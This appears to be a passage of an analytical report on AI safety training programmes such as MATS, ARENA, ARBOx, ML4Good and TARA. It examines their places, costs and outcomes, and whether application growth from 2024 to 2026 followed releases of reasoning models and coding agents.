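The MATS figures also come from an independent fellowship. They are a reasonable defence of MATS, but they can't simply be applied to a programme that now recruits directly for capabilities projects. Anthropic has said how many of its past fellows joined the company to work on safety, and that it has supported many more into safety jobs elsewhere, but not how many now work on capabilities at Anthropic or anywhere else.

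People were already arguing in 2025 about whether all the fellows' research was about safety. A critic objected to two of the six or so papers from a recent round. One found that reasoning models do worse on some problems when they reason for longer. The other developed a way to train models without human-labelled answers, which the critic thought would mainly help companies build stronger models. A defender of the programme replied that research often has unexpected results, and that one unrelated paper and one with mixed uses out of six was a good ratio, given that far more money goes into capabilities than into safety. Others accepted that the researchers were sincere but thought a company's financial interests could still unintentionally influence what it treats as safety research.

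The new tracks partly answer the complaint about labelling, since an applicant to the reinforcement learning track can see in advance that the work may make Claude more capable. But they also strengthen the objection about recruitment, because people who come to Anthropic through a programme known for safety can now end up on a capabilities project.

Closing the company fellowships would remove many paid places and probably exclude some mid-career applicants who could not afford to take a lower-paid one. People would still move to these companies, since MATS and Astra alumni go there too.

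## Bootcamps and regional programmes

Kairos and Constellation describe a usual route into research in which people attend a bootcamp before a fellowship. Cohorts at ARENA, the bootcamp they name, have barely grown. According to ARENA (2026), the sixth round had 27 participants and the seventh, in January and February 2026, had 29. The eighth began in May with 27 and ended with 26 (ARENA, 2026). ARENA expected about 30 for the ninth, in October. But applications doubled between the sixth and eighth rounds, from about 280 to 571.

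ARENA says it wants to expand. Space may be one obstacle, since four people in the eighth round complained that the shared London office had become too crowded to concentrate in. Dropouts before the start also reduce attendance. Nine of the 34 people chosen for the seventh round and eight of the 35 chosen for the eighth couldn't come.

### Five weeks at ARENA

The first week is optional and covers the basics of neural networks. Participants learn PyTorch, a standard machine learning library, and work through backpropagation, the calculation used to adjust a network after an error. Only two people in the eighth round skipped the week.

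The second week covers transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside them. Participants build their own version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and then analyse it. One exercise repeats a well-known study of how GPT-2 completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and participants swap pieces of the network's internal activity between sentences to find which parts produce it. They also train linear probes, simple classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity whether a given concept is present. Several people found this week too fast, and some finished only about half the material.

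The third week covers reinforcement learning. Participants start with small simulated environments and work up to language models. They implement PPO, a widely used training algorithm, and study how companies train models on human preferences or on answers that a computer can check.

In the fourth week, participants write evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They choose a threat that worries them, use a language model to generate questions, and run the test on current models with software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Then they build an AI agent and try to draw particular behaviour out of it. The fifth week is for career advice and a project, usually an attempt to reproduce or extend a published paper. In the eighth round, staff from MATS and Apollo Research gave talks on careers.

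ARENA made its largest additions to the course just before that round, including exercises on reasoning models and AI control. Participants then asked for more material on programming with AI agents.

### What the surveys measured

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills before the first day and on the last day, on a scale from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). In the eighth round, the average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning and from 3.7 to 7.3 in evaluations. Confidence in building an agent with PPO rose from 2.9 to 7.6.

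Those gains are large, but participants rated themselves on the last day of a course they had enjoyed. ARENA had no comparison group, such as applicants who just missed a place, so the survey can't show how much participants would have learned anyway. It also can't show how much they remember three months later.

The scores also depend on who is doing the rating. People in the seventh round rated themselves 4.0 for reinforcement learning at the start, one point higher than those in the eighth, although the eighth had more people who held or were studying for doctorates (12, compared with seven). ARENA suspects that doctoral researchers from other fields were especially aware of what they didn't know. That's plausible, but it would mean that the scores partly reflect how modest people are, as well as how skilled.

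Participants estimated that learning the whole course alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. The reinforcement learning material would have taken 3.3 weeks, but evaluations only 1.3. Participants thought they had improved most in evaluations, but also that they could have taught themselves that subject almost as quickly.

The main benefit of a bootcamp may be that it helps people finish the material, rather than learn it faster. One participant said the course gave them the structure and motivation to do the work at all. People who took a part-time version in Australia estimated their chance of finishing the ARENA material alone at 42% on average.

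The surveys provide little evidence about the course's effect on jobs. Of the 26 people who finished the course, six had full-time AI safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course.

### Courses outside London and Berkeley

The programme most similar to ARENA is ARBOx, the Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford, which teaches a shortened ARENA syllabus in two weeks. The Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) announced the first round in *Apply for ARBOx* (2024) and had reached the fourth by summer 2026 (*Apply for ARBOx4*, 2026). Participants needn't be Oxford students. OAISI planned a second stream for generalists in 2026 but dropped it.

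Some people question whether ARENA needs five weeks, because alumni of the two-week ARBOx have gone on to MATS, LASR Labs and Anthropic. This might suggest that both courses help mainly as a line on a CV, but James Lester, who has worked on admissions and evaluation for ARBOx, doesn't think that is the whole explanation. Participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped their technical skills, and rated its value as a signal much lower. But they are poorly placed to judge the signal because they don't see how fellowships assess their applications. Lester thinks much of the benefit is confidence and a sense of direction, which wouldn't grow in proportion to the number of weeks. Lester also warns that ratings at the end of a course can mislead, and says OAISI is doing a six-month follow-up.

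ML4Good covers more countries and is less technical. It began in France in 2022 and had spread to Switzerland, Germany, the UK, Brazil and Colombia by the time it advertised its Colombian camp. It held a camp in Singapore in September 2025. Each camp lasts eight days and is free apart from travel. ML4Good scheduled six camps for spring 2026 and then added four for September and October, with one in East Asia to follow (ML4Good, 2026). Four of these ten camps were for people interested in governance and strategy. With about 20 people each, the ten would have roughly 200 places, more than twice as many as ARENA's three rounds that year.

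These camps are also cheap. Carolina Oliveira, who then worked for ML4Good, told Gaspar that a camp cost about €30,000 on average, or €1,500 a person. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. If the grant covered three rounds of 28 people, it came to about £9,700 a person, though ARENA's course is several times as long and runs in an expensive city.

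TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is for people who can't leave a job or a family for a month. Participants meet in their own city on 14 Saturdays and work in pairs through parts of the ARENA course, with a teaching assistant on a video link. The full course would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning in the first year. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 46 people applied for that round, 21 got places and 19 finished. Participants paid a A$150 deposit and got A$165 back if they finished. The course cost A$899 a person to run, a figure that depends on free rooms and on organisers who were volunteers or paid from other grants.

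TARA then grew quickly. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, reported about 75 acceptances across six cities for the first round of 2026. TARA's *One week left* (2026) lists 12 possible cities for the second round, including Bangalore, Delhi and Hyderabad, with the final choice depending on where the strongest applicants were.

Other regional programmes are closer to fellowships. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship gives a small group a summer to work on a project. In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month research fellowship on cooperative AI, which concerns how AI systems and people can work together without conflict. Its *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* (2025) gives a budget of about $20,500 per fellow, nearly half of it for stipends. At that point the organisers had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15, and they ended up with 10, according to the Cooperative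 AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

Most of these programmes are free, but the University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* (2026) summer bootcamp charges £3,000 and offers some scholarships. It is open to researchers from universities, industry and government, whose employers might pay the fee.

| Programme | Place | Start | Length | Places | Funder |
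|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condor Camp South Africa | South Africa | November 2024 | – | 24 | – |
| OAISI's ARBOx, first round | Oxford | 6 January 2025 | 2 weeks | – | – |
| TARA, first round | Sydney and Melbourne | 1 March 2025 | 14 weeks, part-time | 21 | Ryan Kidd of MATS |
| Sydney AI Safety Fellowship | Sydney | 10 January 2026 | 10 weeks, 7 in person | – | – |
| Cooperative AI Foundation's research fellowship | Cape Town | January 2026 | 3 months | 10 | The foundation and two other funds |
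| TARA, first round of 2026 | Six Asia-Pacific cities | March 2026 | 14 weeks, part-time | About 75 | – |
| ML4Good, spring camps | Europe, South Africa and Canada | From 11 April 2026 | 8 days | About 20 each | – |
| OAISI's ARBOx, fourth round | Oxford | 28 June 2026 | 2 weeks | – | – |
| University of Warwick bootcamp | Warwick | 13 July 2026 | 8 weeks | – | Fees, with scholarships |
| ML4Good, autumn camps | UK and France | From 2 September 2026 | 8 days | About 20 each | – |

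A dash means the organisers' announcement or write-up doesn't give the figure. ML4Good has received at least one outside grant, of $140,382, listed in Open Philanthropy's *ML4Good*.

### Pathfinder and the university groups

Many students first come across AI safety through a university club. Kairos supports the people who run these clubs through its Pathfinder fellowship, with money for events and computing and advice from an experienced organiser. In autumn 2025, the fellowship had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries. They aren't research trainees, so they don't belong in a count of research fellows.

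Pathfinder has since grown to more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 when Kairos began. Part of that rise is a transfer from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, which used to pay many university organisers directly. It closed that scheme in 2025 and handed the job to Kairos, according to Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*. Some organisers who look new in Pathfinder's figures probably had Open Philanthropy's support before.

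The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, found AI safety groups at only 37 of the top 100 US universities. It looks for students who could start new groups, because most so far have depended on someone volunteering with little guidance.

Kairos has traced about 80 people from its programmes to full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations. Staff searched for past participants with an AI agent and checked each match by hand, so they may have missed some. The total also combines Pathfinder with SPAR, which had 309 participants from 55 countries in autumn 2025 alone, so it doesn't show how many of these careers began in a student club.

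### New people or the same people

TARA is the best evidence that a regional course can reach people whom programmes in London and Berkeley would miss. Participants must live in one of its cities, and 45% of the first group were working full-time. Six months later, TARA reported that 29% had won places on competitive fellowships such as SPAR and LASR Labs, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. After a year, 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked had done one or the other. Nineteen people finished the course, so the share of all graduates is between 47% and 68%, depending on what happened to the other four.

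Some TARA participants might have entered AI safety anyway, since the programme picked the more promising half of its applicants. But people could take the course without moving or giving up a salary, and this very likely brought in a few who would otherwise have stayed out of the field.

These courses also depend closely on the established programmes as next steps for their graduates. TARA set out to prepare people for MATS and LASR Labs, and OAISI advertises ARBOx partly by naming the same two programmes. This makes sense for graduates who want a mentor, because most full-time fellowships are in London or Berkeley. It also means a regional course can find new people and still send them to the same few places.

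ML4Good's record is less clear. It recruits people who live in or near each camp's region, which should widen the field, but Oliveira told Gaspar that reaching people outside the existing circle was a persistent problem. ML4Good also prefers applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course. Some alumni have found work outside the two hubs, at places such as the European Commission and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Others have gone to MATS and the UK's AI Security Institute. ML4Good doesn't say how many went to each.

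The 10 fellows in the Cape Town programme came from eight countries, only two of them in Africa (South Africa and Sudan). This mix fits one of the organisers' aims, to give researchers who struggle to get British or American visas a place to work. It does less for another aim, to give African researchers a way into the field.

Of Condor Camp's 24 participants in South Africa, about six went on to build up AI safety activities there, including the first student groups at two universities, Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Eight applied for entry-level positions such as Anthropic's fellowship. All passed the first screening, but only about two got further. The number of participants who saw funding as a barrier rose from five to ten during the camp, perhaps because they had found out what the next step would cost.

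Nobody can yet work out how many participants overall are new and how many were already on their way to a hub. ARENA lists participants' countries and OAISI lists its alumni's destinations, but neither gives the number of people for each. Kairos is testing a shared database, Talent Commons, in which programmes can record participants who consent. If enough programmes join, it could be used to track a person from a camp in South Africa to a fellowship in Berkeley.

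Even without that database, the regional courses are too small to account for the recent surge in applications. ML4Good's ten camps and TARA's first round had about 275 places in 2026. If all of those people had applied to SPAR's latest round for the first time, they would have made up about 8% of the increase of 3,600. University clubs could have contributed more, since a single organiser can introduce dozens of students to the subject, but Kairos counts only the organisers.

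## Application counts from 2024 to 2026

MATS recorded 1,184 applications for summer 2024 and 2,210 for summer 2026, a rise of 87%. Applications to ARENA rose by between 63% and 73% from early 2025 to early 2026. The ARENA figure is better evidence of growing demand, because ARENA kept roughly the same number of places and seems to have counted applications the same way throughout. MATS appears to have changed what it counts just before its biggest rise. If so, the number of people who sent MATS an initial application form may not have grown between summer 2025 and summer 2026.

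### Five rounds at MATS

MATS gives totals of completed applications for five cohorts, numbered 6.0 to 10.0.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Change from previous cohort | Change from same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 1,184 | – | – |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 878 | −26% | – |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 1,454 | +66% | +23% |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 1,296 | −11% | +48% |
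| Summer 2026 (10.0) | 2,210 | +71% | +52% |

Winter cohorts attract fewer applicants than summer ones, perhaps because students are more available in the summer, so the fairest comparison is with the same season a year earlier. Summer applications rose by 23% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, while winter applications rose by 48%. Over the two years from summer 2024 to summer 2026, applications grew by a factor of 1.87, or about 37% a year.

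That rate is calculated as if the summer rounds were a year apart, but the application deadlines were closer together. First-stage applications for summer 2025 closed on 18 April 2025, according to MATS. The deadline for summer 2026 was 18 January, according to the host of *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd. The 52% rise therefore took nine months, a pace of about 75% a year. If the summer 2024 round also closed in April, applications grew by about 43% a year over the whole period.

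MATS has since closed applications for two more rounds, autumn 2026 and winter 2027, but doesn't appear to have published a total for either. The analysis behind the table, which predates both deadlines, forecast at least as many applications for autumn as for summer. Even if MATS published the autumn total, there would be no total from an earlier autumn to compare it with.

### Finished applications or first forms

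Kidd put the acceptance rate for summer 2025 at 4.3% of first-stage applicants, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. In the January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said the most recent programme accepted 4% to 5% of people who sent the first form and 6.5% to 7% of those who went on to apply to particular mentors.

The published total of 1,454 applicants for summer 2025 almost certainly leaves out people who sent only the first form. Dividing the 98 fellows counted in MATS's *Summer 2025* by that total gives 6.7%, which matches the rate for people who completed every stage. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a study of a coding test, also labels the people in this total and the two winter totals "completers". Dividing 98 by the 4.3% rate for first-stage applicants gives about 2,280 applicants, so around 830 people, more than a third,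 started an application but did not finish it.

The summer 2026 total counts everyone who submitted the first form, whereas the summer 2025 total counts only finished applications. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 people at the start of the process, before any rejections, which is the published total of 2,210 minus seven duplicates. The 2,203 include 212 people whom MATS rejected after the first form, and who therefore could not have completed every stage.

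How much applications grew depends on how one corrects for this.

| Comparison | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | 1,454 | 2,210 | +52% |
| First forms in both years | About 2,280 | 2,203 | −3% |
| Finished applications, on a generous assumption for 2026 | 1,454 | 1,991 | +37% |

The last row assumes that all 1,991 people who passed the first screen in 2026 would have finished their applications if MATS had let them. This is too generous, given how many people failed to finish in 2025. The old definition doesn't work for 2026 either, because MATS invited only 804 people to the final stage, based on how many applications it wanted its mentors to read rather than how many people wanted a place.

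The 3% fall is an inference because MATS has not published its first-stage total for 2025. The estimate of 2,280 depends on a rounded percentage, although rounding alone would move it only between about 2,250 and 2,310. It also assumes that Kidd divided the number of fellows by the number of applicants. If Kidd used the number of offers, which usually exceeds the number of fellows, the 2025 total would be higher and the fall steeper.

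A flat total would also be surprising. MATS shortened its form for summer 2026, and Kidd said in January that it had only just begun to advertise, by sponsoring podcasts and NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Both changes should have increased the number of first-stage applications. The first stage in 2025 may have been even quicker to complete than the shortened form, in which case the 2025 total would include more people with only a passing interest. Without seeing the 2025 form or knowing how many people submitted it, one can say only that growth between the two summers was probably well below 52%.

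The two kinds of count measure very different levels of commitment. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an accepted fellow estimates spending two hours on the first form for autumn 2026, four hours on tests and 20 to 25 hours on essays for nine streams. The fellow thought 12 hours on essays would be enough for most similar applicants. Even then, finishing the application would take at least two working days, so a count of first forms is much more sensitive to advertising and passing curiosity than a count of completed applications.

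Correcting for the change also lowers the longer-term growth rate. If the number of finished applications changed in proportion to the number of first forms after summer 2025, annual growth from summer 2024 to summer 2026 was about 9%. Under the generous assumption, it was about 30%, still below the published 37%. All three rates are based on a gap of exactly two years between the cohorts.

The 48% rise between the two winters, from 878 applicants to 1,296, is more reliable because both totals cover people who finished their applications. But MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the review process also changed. Each stream reviewed its own applicants until summer 2025, and MATS added some central review for winter 2026. This doesn't seem to have made applications easier to finish. Scores on the same coding test exist for 924 of the winter 2026 applicants (71%),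 compared with 499 (57%) a year earlier. More people finished even though a larger share of them had taken a test, which suggests that demand for MATS was growing before the count changed.

### Who produced the MATS figures

The MATS totals come from 31 analyses prepared to help plan selection for autumn 2026. The analyses have no named author and are on a general web-hosting service instead of MATS's own website. They use MATS application records, mentor ratings and alumni data, so whoever produced them very probably had access to internal files. An AI coding assistant may have done some of the work, since a note about a faulty form describes the problem as "saved to project memory".

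The table shows that the share of applicants with a bachelor's degree fell from 44% to 35% over the first four cohorts, while the share with a doctorate rose from 20% to 28%. The written commentary beside it is unreliable, as it describes a slow shift in the opposite direction, towards applicants with fewer formal qualifications.

The doctoral share then drops to 8% in summer 2026, almost certainly because of a problem with the data. The percentages for that cohort add up to only 75%, while those for every other cohort add up to about 100%. Depending on who is in the missing quarter, the true doctoral share could be from 8% to about 33%. The table therefore can't show whether the extra applicants in 2026 were more or less qualified than earlier ones.

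There are also smaller slips. The commentary describes the summer 2026 pool as about twice the size of the winter 2024–25 pool, but it was two and a half times as large. The analysis, dated 10 May 2026, says the summer programme had just started, but it was due to run from June to August.

The application totals are more reliable. The 2025 figure is consistent with the acceptance rate Kidd gave separately, and the 126 offers and 63 waiting-list places for summer 2026 add up to the 189 people whom streams ranked. Each cohort's records contain 3 to 24 duplicates, but removing them would not change any total by more than 2%. The totals are therefore usable if one works out what each covers and ignores the commentary.

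### Repeat applicants and multiple tracks

The five totals add up to 7,022 applications, but they came from fewer people. In summer 2026, 567 applicants had applied to MATS before and 1,633 had not, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so about 26% were returning applicants. The form asked whether people had applied before but not when, so the answers can't show how many different people applied across the five rounds.

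If the share of returning applicants rose over time, some of the growth came from people reapplying, and the number of first-time applicants grew more slowly than the total. The summer 2026 figure alone cannot show whether the share rose. MATS would need to publish the number of first-time applicants in each round to show how many new people it is attracting.

Adding up applications by subject would inflate the numbers further, because people could choose several tracks. In summer 2026, 1,683 people chose the Empirical track, 687 Theory, 445 Policy & Strategy, 373 Technical Governance and 277 Compute Infrastructure. The 2,203 applicants made 3,465 choices, about 1.6 each. About three-quarters of them chose Empirical, so the MATS totals mostly reflect demand for experimental work on AI models.

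Totals for different programmes overlap too: the author of *My MATS 11.0 application experience* had already applied without success to Astra and OpenAI's fellowship.

### ARENA as a gauge of demand

MATS has added places, mentors and subjects since 2024, and each addition could attract people who would not have applied to a smaller programme. ARENA has changed much less. Its fourth round, in 2024, had 33 in-person participants, and every later round with a published report has had between 27 and 29. The programme's length, location and selection stages have stayed the same.

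| ARENA round | Application window | Applications | People selected | People who started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 30 January to 15 February 2025 | About 330 or 350 | 33 | 28 |
| Sixth | 6 to 21 June 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 27 |
| Seventh | 30 September to 18 October 2025 | About 370 | 34 | 29 |
| Eighth | 24 February to 8 March 2026 | 571 | 35 | 27 |

ARENA gave a total of about 350 for the fifth round shortly after it ended, and about 330 in a later report from the seventh round. For the eighth round, ARENA reports 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. The figure of 35 is probably right, because it fits the number who dropped out before the start. The 29 people who started the seventh round include four whom ARENA had accepted in earlier rounds.

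Applications fell by 15% to 20% between the fifth and sixth rounds, then rose by 32% in the seventh and 54% in the eighth. The fifth and eighth rounds are the best to compare because both took applications early in the year. Over the nearly 13 months between them, applications rose by 63% if the fifth round had 350, or by 73% if it had 330.

With so few rounds, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Applications were at their lowest in the sixth round, and measured from there they doubled in under nine months, which is growth of about 170% a year. This makes the trend look far steeper than comparing early 2025 with early 2026 does.

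A longer application period can't explain the increase, because the eighth round was open for only 13 days, compared with 16 to 19 for the others. It attracted about 44 applications a day, more than double the rate in any earlier round, but this average isn't very meaningful because most people probably apply close to the deadline.

ARENA also did not report a new advertising campaign. It advertised the sixth round on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, in AI safety chat groups and on its own mailing list. It named much the same places for the next two rounds, and said that it kept to narrow channels to reach people who already knew something about AI safety. The rise in applications is therefore less likely to reflect a wave of casual interest from the general public.

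ARENA's application counts are an imperfect measure of demand. Its mailing list keeps growing, as does the number of former participants who can recommend the course. Rejected applicants can reapply, but ARENA doesn't report how many do. The numbers are also small. The eighth round had about 200 more applications than the seventh, and one popular article or a few university groups could account for much of that increase. Even so, a sustained rise from 280 to 571 applications over three rounds, with the same number of places, is hard to explain without a real increase in demand.

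This series also covers a shorter period than the MATS one, from early 2025 to March 2026. ARENA has not yet reported on its ninth round, which was due to start in October 2026. The series therefore can't show whether demand was already growing in 2024 or whether the increase continued after spring 2026.

### Growth rates for MATS and BlueDot

Published estimates of how fast MATS applications are growing range from 40% to 80% a year. *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (Kidd, 2025) gave 70% in September 2025, and *AI safety undervalues founders* gives 80%. By January 2026, Kidd was giving 40% to 70%, "depending upon how you slice it", and guessed that growth would continue at about 50% a year.

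Kidd didn't give the totals behind these estimates, but using different starting dates can produce almost the whole range. Longterm Wiki lists 461 applicants for summer 2023, which allows a longer comparison than the MATS series alone.

| Period | Applications at start | Applications at end | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 to summer 2025 | 461 | 1,454 | 1.8 times |
| Summer 2023 to summer 2026 | 461 | 2,210 | 1.7 times |
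| Winter 2024–25 to winter 2026 | 878 | 1,296 | 1.5 times |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2026 | 1,184 | 2,210 | 1.4 times |
| Summer 2024 to summer 2025 | 1,184 | 1,454 | 1.2 times |
| Summer 2025 to summer 2026, first forms only | About 2,280 | 2,203 | 0.97 times |

These calculations show how the estimates could differ, but Kidd may have arrived at them another way. The highest rates depend on starting in 2023, when MATS was much smaller. If Longterm Wiki's figure is right and covers the same kind of application, the total grew by a factor of 2.6 between summer 2023 and summer 2024, much faster than in either of the next two years. Averages that include that year overstate recent growth.

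The definition of an application matters just as much. Comparing the 461 applicants in summer 2023 with the estimated 2,280 first forms for summer 2025 would give growth of 2.2 times a year, rather than 1.8. If all 461 had finished their applications, the higher rate would come partly from comparing finished applications with first forms. The published rise for summer 2026 also comes partly from comparing different measures.

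The estimates for BlueDot are much higher. In September 2025, Kidd passed on a figure from Josh Landes that BlueDot's applications were growing by a factor of 4.7 a year. In the January interview, Kidd put the growth at 370% a year. An increase of 370% is the same as multiplying by 4.7, so the second figure is probably a repeat of the first and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Growth that fast can't have lasted long. At that rate, BlueDot's 450 applications in 2022 would have grown to about 47,000 in 2025. The rate probably covers a shorter period and may combine several courses. Kidd also thought the growth was too fast to continue and attributed it mainly to BlueDot's advertising.

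BlueDot also requires much less than MATS or ARENA, so its applications can multiply without a similar rise in the number of people ready for full-time research. Some BlueDot students will later apply to fellowships, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how many.

Other fellowships also received unusually large numbers of applications. In 2025 a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy described at least four such cases in about a year. A funder sees figures from many programmes, so this is useful evidence that the growth went beyond MATS and ARENA. But the grantmaker was arguing for more funding for such programmes and said these numbers weren't typical, so the cases don't show how fast applications grew at most fellowships.

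## Whether applications rose after reasoning models and agents were released

Applications did not jump after the first reasoning models were released. Going by published totals, applications to MATS grew more slowly that year than in the year before or the year after. Growth picked up in the second half of 2025, after coding agents had come into wide use, first at MATS and then more sharply at ARENA. But funders also made larger grants that year, programmes advertised more, and several warnings about AI were widely read, so the timing alone can't show that agents caused the faster growth.

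### Releases and application windows

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 would place among the top 500 US students in a qualifying exam for the national mathematics olympiad. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which it said performed as well as o1 (DeepSeek, 2025). Anyone could download R1, adapt it and sell the result.

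Coding agents spread during 2025. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February and fully released it in May, the same month OpenAI launched its Codex agent. Stronger models came out in November and December, and many programmers began giving agents whole tasks instead of single functions.

The table lists these releases alongside the application windows. Kidd announced the winter 2024–25 round of MATS on 21 September 2024, nine days after o1-preview came out.

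| Period | AI releases | Application windows | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | MATS winter 2024–25, from about 21 September | 878 |
| January–February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | ARENA's fifth round, 30 January to 15 February | About 330 or 350 |
| February–April 2025 | Claude Code (preview) | MATS summer 2025, 19 March to 18 April | 1,454 |
| May–June 2025 | Claude Code (full release), Codex | ARENA's sixth round, 6 to 21 June | About 280 |
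| August–October 2025 | GPT-5 | MATS winter 2026, in about September | 1,296 |
| August–October 2025 | GPT-5 | ARENA's seventh round, 30 September to 18 October | About 370 |
| November 2025 – January 2026 | Gemini 3, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | MATS summer 2026, 16 December to 18 January | 2,210 |
| February–March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | ARENA's eighth round, 24 February to 8 March | 571 |

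Each of these application windows opened within two months of a notable release, so any rise in applications would have followed one. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that the releases caused a rise.

### What each pattern would look like

If applications were rising steadily, each round would beat the same season's round a year earlier by about the same percentage, whatever AI companies had just released. In a jump, growth would instead speed up soon after a particular release, at several programmes at once, and applications would then stay at the higher level.

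The delay between becoming interested in AI safety and applying to a programme makes it harder to tell whether a release increased applications. Someone who first worried about AI after trying o1-preview might take a BlueDot course that winter, apply to ARENA in the summer and reach MATS a year later. Others would apply within a week. If the delays vary that much, a sudden burst of interest would produce a gradual rise in applications to MATS. The application counts can therefore rule out a quick response to a release, but not a slow one.

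### MATS around each release

MATS received 878 applications just after o1-preview was released, the fewest in its series. This isn't strong evidence that the release had no effect, because winter rounds are always smaller and there is no comparable total for the previous winter.

The summer 2025 round is more informative because, by the time applications closed, o1-preview had been out for seven months and DeepSeek-R1 for three. MATS received 23% more applications than for summer 2024. If Longterm Wiki's figure for 2023 is right, applications had grown by a factor of 2.6 from 2023 to 2024, so growth slowed when a quick response to reasoning models should have raised it.

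Growth then recovered before the stronger agents of late 2025 were released. The winter 2026 cohort, which took applications in about September 2025, had 48% more applicants than a year earlier. This is the most reliable increase in the series, and whatever caused it happened between autumn 2024 and autumn 2025.

Applications then rose by 71%, the biggest increase, from 1,296 for winter 2026 to 2,210 for summer 2026. This is weak evidence of a response to the new agents, because applications also rose by 66% between the previous year's winter and summer rounds. A repeat of that seasonal rise would have produced about 2,150 applications, only 3% fewer than MATS received. The apparent change in what MATS counts would also inflate its latest total.

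### How the baseline changes the verdict

Whether the summer 2026 total of 2,210 applications was a jump or a disappointment still depends on the growth one expected. It was well above the roughly 1,790 that MATS would have received if summer applications had kept growing at 23% a year, but below the roughly 2,470 it would have received at the 70% annual growth rate Kidd gave in September 2025.

Both forecasts treat the two rounds as a year apart, but the deadlines were only nine months apart. Allowing for this lowers every forecast.

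| Assumed growth | Forecast for a full year | Forecast for nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 23% a year, as between summer 2024 and summer 2025 | 1,790 | 1,700 |
| 48% a year, as between the two winter rounds | 2,150 | 1,950 |
| 70% a year, Kidd's estimate | 2,470 | 2,170 |

With the shorter gap, 2,210 is slightly above even the forecast based on Kidd's estimate, and the shortfall disappears.

None of the three rates is a neutral baseline. The 23% comes from a single pair of rounds, and Kidd's 70% probably reaches back to 2023. The winter rate is the best because it is recent and compares similar rounds. The published total is 13% above that rate's nine-month forecast of 1,950. But at most 1,991 of the summer 2026 applicants could have finished an application under the old rules, only 2% above the forecast. The MATS figures therefore give little sign that the agents released in late 2025 changed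 its growth.

### The sharper rise at ARENA

ARENA's figures fit a jump better. Applications showed no clear trend over its first three rounds in the series, and a straight line through those rounds reaches 350 to 370 applications by March 2026. ARENA received 571, at least 200 more. The earlier rounds were all within about 55 applications of the line.

Applications to ARENA did not grow steadily from the fifth round to the eighth. At a constant growth rate, ARENA would have received about 400 in June 2025 and about 470 that October. It received about 100 fewer both times, then made up the difference over the next five months.

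ARENA advertised the sixth, seventh and eighth rounds on the same terms, so a better offer can't explain the rise.

The main weakness of this evidence is that June may be a slow month for applications, when students have exams or summer plans. ARENA has only one pair of rounds from the same time of year, and that pair can't show when in the year the growth happened.

Applicants rejected by MATS could also explain the increase, independently of AI releases. MATS moved its summer deadline from April to January and promised first results by the end of that month, so it was turning people away in the weeks before ARENA opened. It rejected about 1,400 applicants before the final stage, and if one in seven had applied to ARENA instead, that would account for the whole increase. Kidd had suggested ARENA to listeners of The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*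 as one of several programmes that would strengthen a later application to MATS.

The previous year's figures are evidence against this explanation. ARENA's sixth round opened in June 2025, seven weeks after the MATS summer deadline, when many rejected applicants should also have been looking for alternatives. Yet it drew the fewest applications of the four rounds.

The steepest rise came later, at SPAR, where applications more than doubled within six months in 2026. Neither MATS nor ARENA has published a total for a round that recent, so it isn't clear whether they had a similar rise. SPAR also expected to accept many more people than before, which may have attracted some of the extra applicants.

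### More places, tracks and money

The simplest alternative explanation is that applications rose because programmes grew. People who would never have applied to a small programme for alignment theorists could now find something in their own field.

MATS's figures give a rough upper limit on how much the new subjects contributed to the increase in applications. Of the five tracks in summer 2026, only Compute Infrastructure had no obvious counterpart in the winter 2024–25 list, and 277 people chose it. If all of them applied only because of that track, they would account for 37% of the published increase of 756 over the previous summer. The true share must be much smaller, since many applicants chose several tracks.

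Higher pay explains even less of the rise in applications. The MATS stipend rose from $12,000 for summer 2025 to $15,000 for summer 2026, but the programme also grew from 10 weeks to 12, so weekly pay rose by only 4%.

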